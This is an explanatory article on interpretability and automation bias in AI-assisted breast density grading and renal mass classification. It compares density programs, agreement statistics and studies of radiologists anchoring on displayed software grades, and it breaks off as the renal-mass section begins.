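# Interpretability and decision support in AI-assisted medical imaging: breast density, renal masses and automation bias

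## Image-reading software and what a clinician can check

Decision-support software in radiology analyzes a medical image and gives a clinician a finding, a category or a probability, but the clinician makes the decision. Some of this software grades breast density, which is how much of the breast is glandular and fibrous tissue rather than fat, from mammograms (breast X-rays). Research models use CT scans to estimate whether a renal mass, a growth in the kidney, is benign or malignant. In both cases, a radiologist is responsible for a result that a program produced. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its output. Much of the medical interest in it is practical, because a radiologist who understands the output may be more likely to notice when it is wrong.

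Breast density matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour on the image and raises the risk of developing one. *Comparison of Visual and Quantra Software Mammographic Density Assessment* (Morciano, Marcazzan and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that women with very dense breasts face four to six times the risk of women with low density. Radiologists record density using four categories in a reporting system called BI-RADS, from A (almost entirely fatty) to D (extremely dense), and count C and D as dense. Density software does not assign scores on the separate BI-RADS scale for suspicion of cancer, which runs from 0 to 6.

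### From scanner to report

At the two Italian breast units that Morciano and colleagues studied, the mammography machine sent processed images from each examination to the PACS, the hospital archive that radiologists read from. It sent the raw images to a server running Quantra, a density program made by Hologic. The server analyzed the images and converted the result to DICOM, the standard format for medical images. Staff could see the density estimate beside the images on the acquisition monitor.

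Another program, MammoScreen BD from the French company Therapixel, takes a folder of images and returns a small data file with one density category for the whole examination. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared its current version in August 2025. According to the company's summary, other hospital software can then display the category on a web page, in a structured report, as an extra image stored with the mammogram, or in the patient worklist. In the worklist, a radiologist may see the category before opening the images. The radiologist then decides on a category and writes it in the report.

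Doctors find most kidney masses by chance, on scans ordered for something else. The European Association of Urology (EAU) 2026 guideline on kidney cancer cites a study in which 87% of patients with tumours at the earliest stage were diagnosed this way. To examine a mass, staff scan the patient before injecting contrast dye, in an early arterial phase, and as the dye fills the kidney tissue. If the solid part brightens by at least 15 Hounsfield units (the CT brightness scale), it contains living tumour.

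IRISeg, a kidney program from the surgical-robot maker Intuitive Surgical that the FDA cleared in December 2025, outlines the kidney tissue, arteries, veins and urine-collecting system, but the user has to mark masses by hand. The resulting 3D model is for planning surgery, not for diagnosis. Models that give a probability of cancer remain largely investigational, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses* (Buali, Abushloa and colleagues, 2026), so they have no settled place in the radiology report. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some PACS viewers cannot handle structured reports or outlines from CT software already in use, and instead show proprietary overlays or a flat picture of the result.

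### How a network is trained

Many of these programs are convolutional neural networks. *Assessment of the Breast Density Prevalence in Swiss Women* describes a commercial density classifier with 11 convolutional layers followed by 3 fully connected ones. Its developers trained and validated it on 20,578 mammography images from 5,221 women.

A convolutional layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position, the program multiplies each pixel under the filter by the corresponding number, called a weight. It adds up the products and a constant, then passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. This gives a new map with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers do the same to the maps from earlier layers, so their values depend on larger and more complicated arrangements of tissue. The fully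 connected layers combine the values in the last maps into one score per category.

Training sets the weights automatically. *Deep learning*, a survey of review articles on these methods, describes training as a forward pass and a backward pass, repeated many times. Suppose a radiologist has labelled a mammogram B. In the forward pass, the program runs the image through the layers and calculates a probability of 0.40 for B and 0.50 for C. A formula called the loss measures the shortfall as a single number. One common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability for the correct label, which gives 0.92 here. In the backward pass, the program works from the last layer to the first, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the same image now gets 0.45 for B, the loss has fallen to 0.80. For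 training, Therapixel used 108,775 examinations from 32,368 patients at two US sites.

The label records that the breast is a B but not why. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, which could include a quirk of one scanner that happened to coincide with dense breasts in the training hospitals. Individual weights don't correspond to ideas, so even someone with the full file can't find the number for "scattered tissue". A single layer that applies 64 filters, each 3 by 3, to 64 incoming maps has 36,864 weights, and the effect of each depends on all the later layers. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework from researchers at the FDA, uses the term "black box" for this opacity.

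### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Testers score a model against a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. For a renal mass, this is usually pathology, the examination of the tissue. Buali and colleagues describe a model that Maddalo and colleagues built from the CT scans of 85 patients who had surgery for masses under 4 cm, 51 of them cancers and 34 benign. On unseen test data, its sensitivity, the share of cancers that it labelled as cancer, was 0.78. Its specificity, the share of benign masses that it labelled as benign, was 0.63. Both figures depend on where the developers set the cut-off between the two labels. The model's AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off, was 0.79. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen benign mass, so 0.5 would be no better than chance.

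A radiologist can't tell from these numbers how far to trust one particular answer. About 20% of small renal masses prove benign after surgery, according to Buali and colleagues. If the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity on 100 such masses, it would label about 18 of the 80 cancers and about 13 of the 20 benign masses as benign. More than half of its roughly 31 "benign" answers would therefore be wrong.

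Two readers, or a reader and a program, will agree on some cases by luck, so comparing them takes a measure that allows for chance. Take 100 mammograms that two readers sort into dense and non-dense:

| | Reader two: dense | Reader two: non-dense | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader one: dense | 40 | 7 | 47 |
| Reader one: non-dense | 8 | 45 | 53 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100. But if each had handed out the same number of "dense" labels at random, both would have said dense in 0.47 × 0.48, or about 23%, of cases and non-dense in 0.53 × 0.52, or about 28%. Together that makes 50.1% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

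kappa = (0.85 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.70

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

With four ordered categories, testers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Under quadratic weights, confusing B with C counts one ninth as much as confusing A with D. Therapixel reports weighted kappas of 0.89 to 0.93 for MammoScreen BD on three groups of machines, above its pass mark of 0.85. These figures are on a different scale from the 0.70 above, so they cannot be compared with it directly. The weighting also gives only a small penalty for confusing B with C, even though that boundary separates non-dense from dense breasts.

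### Three kinds of check

A radiologist can check whether the software's output fits the image. When Morciano and colleagues reviewed examinations that Quantra had placed in category D, they found some in which a pacemaker, an implant or calcifications overlying the breast had raised the result. A radiologist can spot that error by looking at the image, without knowing anything about the software.

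It is harder for a clinician to tell whether the model's reason was sound. Lago and colleagues distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how well it matches what a human expert would point to, from its fidelity (also called faithfulness), which is how well it matches what the model used. A heat map, an overlay meant to mark the image regions that most influenced the output, may highlight a tumour but omit whatever decided the result. A radiologist can judge plausibility at the workstation, but testing fidelity takes an experiment, such as altering the highlighted region and running the model again.

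A clinician cannot tell from a single scan whether the model is reliable on similar cases. For their demonstration, Lago and colleagues used a lesion detector trained on simulated mammograms of fatty breasts. Its AUC was a perfect 1 on fatty breasts and fell as density rose. A radiologist would have to learn that from test records, which can include few patients from some groups. Therapixel's test on one newer Hologic system, the Envision, included six Asian patients out of 500 (an earlier test on other Hologic machines included 102).

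A model can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, it may assign a category that fits the image but base it on a quirk of the scanner, which leads to errors when the hospital buys a new one.

### Readable models and added explanations

A person can check the reasoning of some models directly. In a small decision tree, for example, the reader can follow the branches and see how each measurement affected the result. Quantra is partly readable. It estimates the volume of fibrous and glandular tissue, divides this by the volume of the whole breast, and feeds the ratio and the distribution of the tissue to a classifier built from images that radiologists had already graded. Someone who knows about the ratio can see why a pacemaker causes errors, since metal blocks far more X-rays than tissue does and the program counts it as very dense breast tissue.

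For a deep network, developers more often add an explanation afterwards, using a separate method that estimates which parts of the image mattered to the finished model. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, consider such methods not highly reliable. They prefer explanations built into the model during training, but say more study is needed on how far even these reveal the model's decisions. A model can come with plenty of explanation and still be hard to interpret, although some authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. It helps to keep "explanation" for anything shown beside an output to indicate why the model gave it, including a confidence score or a sentence of text.

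### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough independent checking, as when a radiologist gives up a correct first reading for wrong advice from the software. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a value already seen. For example, a radiologist who would have graded a breast's density as B might grade it C after seeing a C in the worklist. When the radiologist reads first and sees the software's answer second, the anchor is their own reading, and they tend to keep it even if the software is right.

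Agreement with the software does not show that clinicians rely on it too much, since following good advice is the reason to have the tool. The more important measure is how often they follow wrong advice, which researchers have seldom measured directly. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies, 18 of which recorded what clinicians did with the advice. Of those 18, eight measured overall agreement and two measured agreement with incorrect advice.

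### Why density and renal masses are opposite problems

A radiologist can see on the mammogram everything that a density category describes, but there is no independent truth to grade the category against. Therapixel's reference standard was the majority vote of five experienced breast radiologists, and Morciano and colleagues say that a ground truth was "not possible to define by design" in their study. In their 5,009 examinations, the software agreed with each of two radiologists about as closely as the radiologists agreed with each other. So, except in cases like the pacemaker one, a radiologist who sees a B where the program gives a C may have no way to show that the program is wrong.

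Tissue examination can show whether a renal mass is cancer. The EAU reports that diagnostic core biopsies have a sensitivity of 99.1% and a specificity of 99.7% for cancer. However, about 8% of biopsies give no diagnosis, and current rules bar a definitive diagnosis of oncocytoma, a benign tumour, from a needle sample. According to the EAU, neither CT nor MRI can reliably distinguish cancer from oncocytoma or from a benign angiomyolipoma without visible fat. If software gives a mass an 80% probability of malignancy, a radiologist may therefore be unable to confirm that estimate however long they study the scan.

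Developers can use pathology to measure how often a kidney model is right, but mostly in patients who had surgery. Only about a fifth of renal tumours are biopsied during work-up. Colarieti, Milazzo and colleagues (2026), in *CT-Based Radiomics in Renal Tumors*, warn that a model for grading tumours may not perform as well on masses found by chance as it does in a selected surgical group.

### What radiologists say they want

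Ketabi and colleagues asked 26 radiologists and 20 residents at one university's hospitals 30 questions. Of the 46, 42 said that explainability was a precondition for trusting a model. Asked what makes a model explainable, 86% of senior radiologists (those with more than ten years' experience) and 70% of residents chose a focus on relevant image features, and 79% and 65% chose heat maps. Among the senior group, 86% also chose standard radiological terms and scoring systems, such as BI-RADS, but no residents did. The senior group had about 14 people, so 86% is 12 of them. The split is sharp enough to raise doubts about how the residents understood the option.

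Sixteen residents and 10 senior radiologists said they would look at a model's explanation if the model contradicted their diagnosis. This is a sensible way to settle a disagreement only if the explanation is faithful, and half of the senior group were unsure whether explainable models reveal bias any better than unexplained ones. Most respondents said they could still use an unexplained model in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. When judging outputs, respondents ranked performance first, then the model's confidence, then the quality of its explanations.

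About half of these respondents had no significant experience with machine learning, so many were describing tools they had not yet used. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand who had used chest X-ray software daily for four years. The radiologists wanted to see which part of the image the software's result was based on, its level of confidence and why it had flagged something, but had little wish to understand the whole algorithm. Several had also worked out for themselves which mistakes the software tended to make. "We've learned what it often gets wrong and check those again," said one with eight years in radiology.

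## Breast density: how software assigns a category and how far categories agree

Women with extremely dense breasts have about twice the average woman's risk of breast cancer, according to EUSOBI, the European Society of Breast Imaging. (The four to six times that Morciano and colleagues cite is a comparison with women at low density.)

Tumours and dense tissue both look white on a mammogram, so dense tissue can mask a tumour. A masked tumour may later be found as an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a negative mammogram but before the next scheduled one. In a 2026 study of 200,000 examinations from BreastScreen Norway, the statistician Marthe Larsen and colleagues found 0.5 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations in the lowest density group and 3.1 in the highest, as the trade news site AuntMinnieEurope reported in *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates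 the picture*. Some of that rise would occur even without masking, because women with denser breasts have a higher risk of cancer. But in *Comparison of three algorithms to measure breast density on mammograms*, Peters, van der Waal and colleagues (2026) found in Dutch data that interval cancers also rose with density relative to cancers caught at screening, as would be expected if dense tissue masks tumours.

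The American College of Radiology redefined the four BI-RADS density categories in 2013. The fourth edition of BI-RADS, from 2003, had based them on the percentage of the breast area that looked dense. The fifth bases them on how much the dense tissue might hide a cancer, so a small but compact patch can move a breast from B to C. Gastounioti, Desai and colleagues (2022) report in *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk* that more women have fallen into C and D since the change.

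### What follows from a category

In the United States, whether a woman's breast density is rated B or C determines what she reads after her mammogram, under a national notification rule that the FDA began enforcing on September 10, 2024. The radiologist's report must contain one of four sentences, one per category, listed on the FDA's *Important Information* page on the rule. The sentence for C is "The breasts are heterogeneously dense, which may obscure small masses."

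The patient gets a separate plain-language summary, which has only two versions. Both explain that dense tissue makes cancer harder to find and raises the risk of developing it. For categories A and B, the summary states that her tissue is not dense. For C and D, it states that her tissue is dense and that other imaging tests may help find cancers in some people. Both versions advise her to talk to her healthcare provider. Facilities must also follow the density laws of 39 states and the District of Columbia where these still apply, according to the information site DenseBreast-info.

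European advice on MRI screening depends on whether a woman's breast density is category C or D. In *Breast cancer screening in women with extremely dense breasts* (2022), EUSOBI recommends offering an MRI scan every two to four years to women aged 50 to 70 in category D. It also asks screening providers to tell all women their density, and accepts that MRI may not be available everywhere immediately. The society's later general recommendations, *ESR Essentials*, call for a scan at least every four years and list cost and the limited supply of scanners as drawbacks. A screening program would use up scans that other patients need if it put too many women in D, and would leave some women with mammography alone if it put too few there.

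### Volume from X-ray physics

Volpara, a program from Volpara Health, estimates how much of the breast's volume is dense tissue. Fibrous and glandular tissue absorbs more X-rays than fat does, so less of the beam reaches the detector behind it. The program takes the signal at each pixel of the raw image and combines it with the machine's settings, the compression of the breast and the expected absorption of each tissue. In simplified form, the calculation for one pixel is:

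dense thickness = ln(S_fat / S) / (μ_dense − μ_fat)

S is the signal at that pixel, and S_fat is the signal that pure fat of the same total thickness would give. Each μ is the absorption of a tissue per centimetre. Suppose the two absorption values differ by 0.3 per centimetre and the signal is 74% of the pure-fat signal. The logarithm of 1/0.74 is about 0.30, so there is about 1 cm of dense tissue at that point. If the plates compress the breast to 5 cm, that column of tissue is 20% dense. The program adds up the dense tissue in all the columns and divides the total by the volume of the breast.

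It then turns the percentage into a category, under one of two rules:

| Category | Fourth-edition rule: average of both breasts | Fifth-edition rule: higher of the two breasts |
|---|---|---|
| A | below 4.5% | below 3.5% |
| B | 4.5% to 7.5% | 3.5% to 7.5% |
| C | 7.5% to 15.5% | 7.5% to 15.5% |
| D | above 15.5% | above 15.5% |

If a woman's breasts measure 6.8% and 8.0% density, the fourth-edition rule uses the average, 7.4%, and assigns category B. The fifth-edition rule assigns category C because it uses the higher value, 8.0%. In the United States, the same images and measurements would therefore give her a "not dense" summary under the fourth-edition setting and a "dense" summary under the fifth.

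Peters and colleagues applied the fourth- and fifth-edition rules to mammograms from 61,514 women in the Dutch screening programme. Switching from the fourth to the fifth moved 13,806 women from A to B, 2,019 from B to C and 760 from C to D. In all, 27% of the women changed category although their measurements stayed the same.

A radiologist who can see the two percentages and knows the rule can check that last step with simple arithmetic, and would notice that this woman is a borderline case. The volume is much harder to check, because people judge the area that looks white and cannot see that a breast is 8.0% dense by volume rather than 7.4%. The scale is also unintuitive, since a breast that is more than 90% fat by volume can count as dense. The radiologist can still look for things that would disrupt the physics-based calculation, such as an implant or a pacemaker, or ask why two breasts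 that look alike have very different values.

### Area on the image

The density tool from the company iCAD measures the area of the whole breast and the area of the dense tissue on the image, then divides the dense area by the whole area. If the breast covers 150 square centimetres and the dense tissue covers 30, the density is 20%. The tool then assigns a category from A to D. The ratio doesn't include thickness, so a thin sheet of dense tissue and a thick lump count equally if they cover the same area and the program recognizes both as dense.

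This is the easiest of the methods to check by eye, if the workstation shows which pixels the program counted. A radiologist could then see if it had included part of the chest muscle, for example, or missed a pale region. Gastounioti and colleagues describe several research networks that produce such a density map. The map is the measurement itself, unlike a heat map, which is an estimate of what influenced a network's answer. Even with a perfect map, the radiologist would need to know the cut-offs between categories.

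### Models trained on radiologists' grades

Other programs learn the categories from examples. Hologic trained Quantra 2.2 on mammograms that expert radiologists had graded under the fifth edition. Morciano and colleagues say the program feeds a volume ratio into a classifier, but Peters and colleagues say the classifier uses patterns and textures and that the program no longer estimates volume. A volume ratio would give a reader a much better idea than texture features of which objects would cause errors.

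The developers of deep networks also use radiologists' grades as the correct answers, because they have no better reference. Gastounioti and colleagues point out that measuring the true amount of dense tissue would require removing the breast, and that tracing it by hand on thousands of images would take far too long. So a network learns to predict the grade a radiologist would have given, and it also learns any habits those radiologists shared.

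Researchers have tried to weaken that dependence. *Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability* (Watanabe, Retson and colleagues, 2023) describes a model from the company CureMetrix that learns from a set of human grades, grades unlabelled mammograms, and then trains further on those. This reduces the influence of individual readers' quirks, but the human grades still determine the boundaries between categories.

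Training choices can also shift the boundaries between categories. Gastounioti and colleagues describe an experiment by Chang and colleagues with mammograms from 21,759 women. Networks trained on equal numbers of each category assigned the four categories in different proportions from networks trained on a random sample. In effect, a deep network also has cut-offs, but nobody can look them up, so the radiologist can only compare the single category it gives with their own impression.

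### Three programs on the same mammograms

Peters and colleagues ran Volpara, Quantra and iCAD on one examination from each of their 61,514 women, so differences between patients can't explain any disagreement. This is how the programs divided them:

| Program | A | B | C | D | Dense (C or D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volpara, fourth-edition rule | 33.2% | 33.8% | 25.9% | 7.2% | 33.0% |
| Volpara, fifth-edition rule | 10.7% | 53.0% | 27.9% | 8.4% | 36.3% |
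| Quantra | 14.4% | 44.8% | 34.3% | 6.5% | 40.8% |
| iCAD | 23.5% | 49.6% | 23.7% | 3.1% | 26.9% |

Quadratic-weighted kappas between pairs of methods ranged from 0.725, for Quantra and iCAD, to 0.826, for Volpara's two rules. On the scale that Peters and colleagues used, a kappa above 0.60 indicates good agreement. The methods rarely disagreed by more than one category.

The agreement measured by those kappas looks weaker when converted into MRI invitations. If a programme in which every woman was eligible offered MRI to all those in category D, it would send about 3,100 invitations per 100,000 women with iCAD, 6,500 with Quantra, 7,200 with Volpara's fourth-edition rule and 8,400 with its fifth-edition rule. With one scan every four years, the yearly total per 100,000 women would range from about 780 scans with iCAD to 2,100 with Volpara's fifth-edition rule.

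The programs also put partly different women in each category. Volpara's fifth-edition rule and Quantra had the highest kappa of any two products from different vendors, at 0.795. Of the 6,001 women that either program put in category D, only 3,200 were put there by both. The two programs differed on whether 7,131 women (11.6%) had dense breasts, and Quantra and iCAD differed on this for 15%. If the radiologist followed the software, the summary each of these women received under the US rule would depend on which program her clinic had bought.

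Most of the disagreement over categories seems to come from the cut-offs. Volpara's volume percentage and iCAD's area percentage had a rank correlation of 0.90, which means that they put the women in nearly the same order from least to most dense, but the two programs divided that order into categories at different points.

It would be useful to know which program draws them best, and Peters and colleagues looked for an answer in the cancer registry. By December 2022, after a median of 4.2 years, 777 of the women had developed breast cancer. The risk for women in D was between 1.47 and 1.65 times the risk for women in B, depending on the program, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The AUC for separating women who developed cancer within five years from those who did not was 0.53 to 0.55 for the categories and 0.56 to 0.57 for the underlying percentages. Since 0.5 is chance, density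 alone says little about who will get cancer. (An image-based model built to predict risk directly separates women much better, according to a 2025 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).)

Peters and colleagues also examined women whom one program put in D and at least one other program put lower. Their risk was about as high as for D as a whole, whereas it should have been closer to that of women in B if the D grades had been mistakes. The estimates are imprecise, especially for iCAD, which had only 600 such women, but they give no reason to call one program right and another wrong. A wider D mainly takes in more women at a similar risk. Volpara's fifth-edition D included 5,177 women and 89 of the later cancers, while iCAD's included 1,916 women and 37 of the cancers.

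The study concludes that the tools may be interchangeable for supporting density assessment, but cautions that their shares in categories A and D differ. That conclusion seems right for estimating risk across a population, but it is harder to accept when deciding whether an individual woman qualifies for an MRI. The study used only Hologic machines and included no deep network.

### The same program on different machines

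Larsen and colleagues tested another program, Transpara from ScreenPoint Medical, on 100,000 Norwegian examinations from Siemens machines and 100,000 from Hologic machines. They fixed the size of the density groups in advance, at 15%, 40%, 40% and 5% of all examinations. The top group was therefore the densest 5% of these examinations, regardless of how much dense tissue they showed.

With the same cut-offs for both manufacturers, 3.3% of Siemens examinations and 6.7% of Hologic examinations were in the highest-density group. DenseBreast-info's *Reduced AI Performance in Dense Breasts* reports a median density of 6.7% on Siemens and 7.8% on Hologic. A programme that offered MRI to the highest-density group would invite about twice the proportion of women from Hologic centres as from Siemens centres.

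The gap may come from differences between the women rather than between the machines. No woman in the comparison had a mammogram on both makes, and AuntMinnieEurope reports that the women at Hologic centres more often lived in cities, which may account for part of the gap. To settle this, researchers would need to image the same women on both makes, a few weeks apart.

The program also put the left and right breasts in different groups in 18.5% of examinations. The overall category must then be based on either the denser breast or the average of the two, and Volpara's two rules differ in which they use.

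### Software compared with radiologists

Most studies compare a program with radiologists rather than with another program. Robertson, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between automated/semi-automated measurement and manual assessment of mammographic breast density*, reviewed 26 of them for the UK's screening committee and judged the agreement good overall. But individual kappas ranged from about −0.4 (worse than chance) to 0.83 for Volpara, and from 0.54 to 0.84 for Quantra.

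The reviewers pooled 13 Volpara studies and found that the software called more women dense than radiologists did, by an average of 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 3 points fewer to 10 points more. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between studies goes beyond sampling chance, was 98%, so the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital would see. The pooled difference also compares only totals, so a program could call 40% of women dense, just as the radiologists do, and still misclassify many women.

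Robertson and colleagues could not attribute the variation in agreement to software version, BI-RADS edition or the make of the machine. Two studies in their review, by van der Waal and colleagues and by Youk and colleagues, each used Hologic images, fifth-edition categories and three radiologists. One found a kappa of 0.80 for Volpara and the other 0.48. The studies used different software versions and may also have weighted disagreements differently, since weighting varied across the review.

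Some of the variation comes from the radiologists. In a study by Rigaud and colleagues, seven radiologists graded mammograms from a group of 995 women, and Volpara's kappa was 0.17 with one radiologist and 0.48 with another. *Assessing mammographic density change within individuals across screening rounds* (Olinder, Förnvik and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of US practice in which the share of women rated as having dense breasts ranged from 6.3% to 84.5% depending on the radiologist. The radiologists saw different patients, but no plausible difference between patients would explain so wide a range. A low kappa with one radiologist may therefore reflect that radiologist's grading more than the software's.

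The review's favourable conclusion also warrants caution because in 11 of the 26 studies the authors had developed the software or had links to its maker, and only one study reported its participants' ethnicity.

### Consistency over time

If radiologists vary this much, consistency is an obvious selling point for software. *Artificial intelligence and consistency in patient care* (Holley, Cardoza and colleagues, 2025) tested consistency in 61,177 women who each had at least three screening examinations at a US radiology practice between 2016 and 2021. It compared the grades that 39 radiologists gave in the original reports with those from a deep neural network made by Whiterabbit.ai, where three of the seven authors worked.

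The network gave 81.0% of the women the same category every time, compared with 56.8% for the radiologists. Grades rose and then fell, or fell and then rose, in 4.9% of women with the network and 15.3% with the radiologists. The second comparison is more informative because breasts seldom become denser and then less dense within five years, so most of these reversals must be errors.

Part of the gap arises because different radiologists read a woman's mammograms from year to year. Among women whose examinations were all read by the same radiologist, the radiologists' rate of constant grades rose to 67.0%, still below the network's 81.4%.

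The network's consistency rules out random error, but it doesn't show that the network is more accurate or that its cut-offs are in the right place. A program that put every breast in category B would be consistent in 100% of women, and one that counted a pacemaker as dense tissue would make the same mistake every year. The programs in the Dutch comparison are presumably consistent too, yet they disagree about which women belong in category D.

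Some grades should also change over time, because density falls. Olinder and colleagues used Transpara to measure breast density in 26,056 Swedish women at two screenings about 22 months apart. Average density fell from 10.7% to 10.3%, and from 21.1% to 19.8% in women who started in category D. Over five years, some women near a boundary would cross it. In the US study, 11.4% of women had grades that only moved downward when the network assigned them, compared with 19.6% when radiologists did. The difference could be noise in the radiologists' readings or real declines that the network missed, and the grades alone can't show which. The distinction is of some medical interest because Olinder and colleagues found a slightly smaller fall in women who later developed cancer.

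Holley and colleagues did not test whether seeing the network's grade would make radiologists more consistent. Other groups have tested this, and their results are easy to misread.

### When radiologists see the software's grade

An early and influential case is the network that Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) in Boston installed in January 2018. Lehman, Yala and colleagues (2019), in *Mammographic Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning*, trained it on 41,479 mammograms from 2009 to 2011, using the grade that the radiologist had given at the time. They then measured its agreement with radiologists in three settings:

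| Radiologists' grades | Mammograms | Did they see the network's grade? | Four-category kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports, 2009–2011 | 8,677 | No | 0.67 |
| Consensus of five radiologists | 500 | No | 0.78 |
| Eight radiologists in the clinic, 2018 | 10,763 | Yes | 0.85 |

(These kappas use linear weights, under which confusing B with C counts a third as much as confusing A with D, so they are not comparable with the Dutch ones.)

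In the clinic, the network graded each mammogram before the radiologist opened it. The radiologist then saw the grade and accepted or rejected it (MIT News, *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer*). Exact agreement on the category was 77% in the first comparison and 90% in the clinic. Agreement on whether the tissue was dense or non-dense was 87% and 94%, respectively.

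Anchoring on the displayed grade would produce a rise like this. But several other things changed between the first comparison and the last.

One possible explanation is the quality of the reference. A consensus of five people has less random error than one person's report, and agreement with the consensus reached 0.78 although nobody on the panel had seen the network's answer. But this can't explain the clinic figure of 0.85, because each mammogram there again had a single reader. A fair comparison for that figure is closer to the single-reader 0.67 than to the consensus 0.78.

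The radiologists and patients also differed. Twelve radiologists wrote the original reports and eight worked in the clinic study, and those eight may have graded more alike. The network was trained on grades given before the fifth edition changed the definitions, and by 2018 that edition was five years old. If the clinic radiologists had adopted it, their agreement with the network should have fallen, but it rose, which makes an effect of the display more likely.

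Accepting the software's grade is not always a lapse. Many breasts lie close to a boundary between categories, and a radiologist who is undecided can accept the software's grade without making the report worse. This would raise agreement, but the software would still have made the choice.

Lehman and colleagues had no group of radiologists grading the 2018 mammograms without the display, so their data can't separate these causes. If the original 13% disagreement on dense versus non-dense had persisted, the radiologists would have rejected about 1,400 of the 10,763 grades, but they rejected only 614. Seeing the grade on the screen may therefore have changed the result for up to about 800 women, though the other changes could explain some or all of that difference.

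RSNA's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density* reports Lehman's point that the network was not necessarily wrong in the 6% of cases where radiologists disagreed with it, because human grading is subjective. For the same reason, their agreement in the other 94% doesn't prove it right. Lehman also told Madden Yee that the field still had to settle on a gold standard (*AI effective for assessing breast density*).

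Watanabe and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations by keeping the readers and images the same. Seven radiologists graded 928 pairs of images without help. Four weeks later, they graded them again with the CureMetrix model's category on the screen and indicated whether they agreed with it. The average kappa between radiologists rose from 0.70 to 0.88 for the four categories, and from 0.77 to 0.96 for dense versus non-dense.

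A change of readers or patients can't explain the rise. Practice might explain a little of it, since everyone did the aided session second and no group read the images twice without help. Most of it surely came from the display. Five of the seven radiologists ended up agreeing with the model on at least 97.1% of the images, and a sixth agreed on 92.6%. The seventh rejected 174 of the model's 928 grades, almost 19%, and took 24% longer than without the model, while average reading time across the group fell by 30%. Only 37 of the 174 rejections changed whether the breast counted as dense.

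The paper, several of whose authors worked for CureMetrix, correctly describes the result as a reduction in variability. But seven radiologists who all follow the same suggestion will agree with each other whether the suggestion is good or bad, so a biased model would also have reduced variability. In this experiment, the model matched the median of the radiologists' unaided grades well, with a kappa of 0.87, so they were mostly converging on something close to their own collective view.

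*Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density* (Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that the display changes reports in ordinary practice. The study compared 85,124 screening mammograms from 2017 and 2019 at three sites. Two sites introduced a density network in 2018, and the third never did. After adjustment, the odds that a radiologist would call a mammogram dense fell by 7% and 19% at the two sites with the network and rose by 13% at the third. The study did not assign sites at random, and something else may have changed at one of them. But the opposite trends are hard to explain if the network only matched the grades radiologists were already giving.

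Gastounioti and colleagues cite an earlier report from the same group in which the share of mammograms graded dense fell from 47% to 41% after a community practice adopted the network. That would be 6,000 fewer "dense" notices for every 100,000 women. Dontchos and colleagues suggest that accurate grades could help health systems make better use of scarce extra imaging, but their data show only that the grades changed, not that they became more accurate. If this was the MGH network with its original training, it was trained on grades from 2009 to 2011, before the fifth edition moved more women into categories C and D. It may therefore have shifted radiologists' grades back towards the older standard.

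In 2023 Liane Philpotts and colleagues at Yale presented results for a network trained on more than 33,000 of the university's mammograms. A window automatically showed readers the network's category and a confidence rating, and they could agree or choose another category. Allegretto (2023), in *AI, radiologists match when it comes to classifying breast density*, reports that 164 readers used the network on 93,650 screening mammograms and agreed with its category 99.3% of the time. Philpotts took the result as strong support for using the network as an aid or even on its own.

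Training on local reports would help the network match local habits, and a newer network may be better than the one at MGH, but these are unlikely to fully explain the 99.3% agreement. Gastounioti and colleagues put the usual kappa between radiologists at 0.4 to 0.7, and in the CureMetrix experiment experienced readers disagreed with their own earlier grades when they saw the same images again. A network can't match readers to within 1% on a judgement they don't repeat that exactly themselves, unless they have seen its grade. The 99.3% therefore mostly measures how often readers left the displayed grade unchanged.

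The 606 disagreements are further evidence of this. Readers moved 107 mammograms from B to C and 125 from C to B. Together, these changes affected 0.25% of all the mammograms, whereas the MGH radiologists rejected 6% of the network's dense or non-dense grades. The software may have made fewer errors at Yale, or Yale's readers may have corrected a smaller share of them. Having readers grade a few hundred mammograms with the software's window closed would have helped to show which.

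## Renal masses: how a classifier turns a scan into a probability of cancer

A small renal mass is a solid growth in the kidney up to 4 cm across. Masses of this size account for about half of new kidney cancer diagnoses (Kronstedt, Saffati and colleagues, 2026, *Current controversies with active surveillance management of small renal masses*). The chance that a mass is malignant rises with its size. *A Disease-Centric Vision-Language Foundation Model for Precision Oncology in Kidney Cancer* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Bhindi and colleagues that this chance is 68% for tumours up to 1 cm and more than 90% for those over 4 cm.

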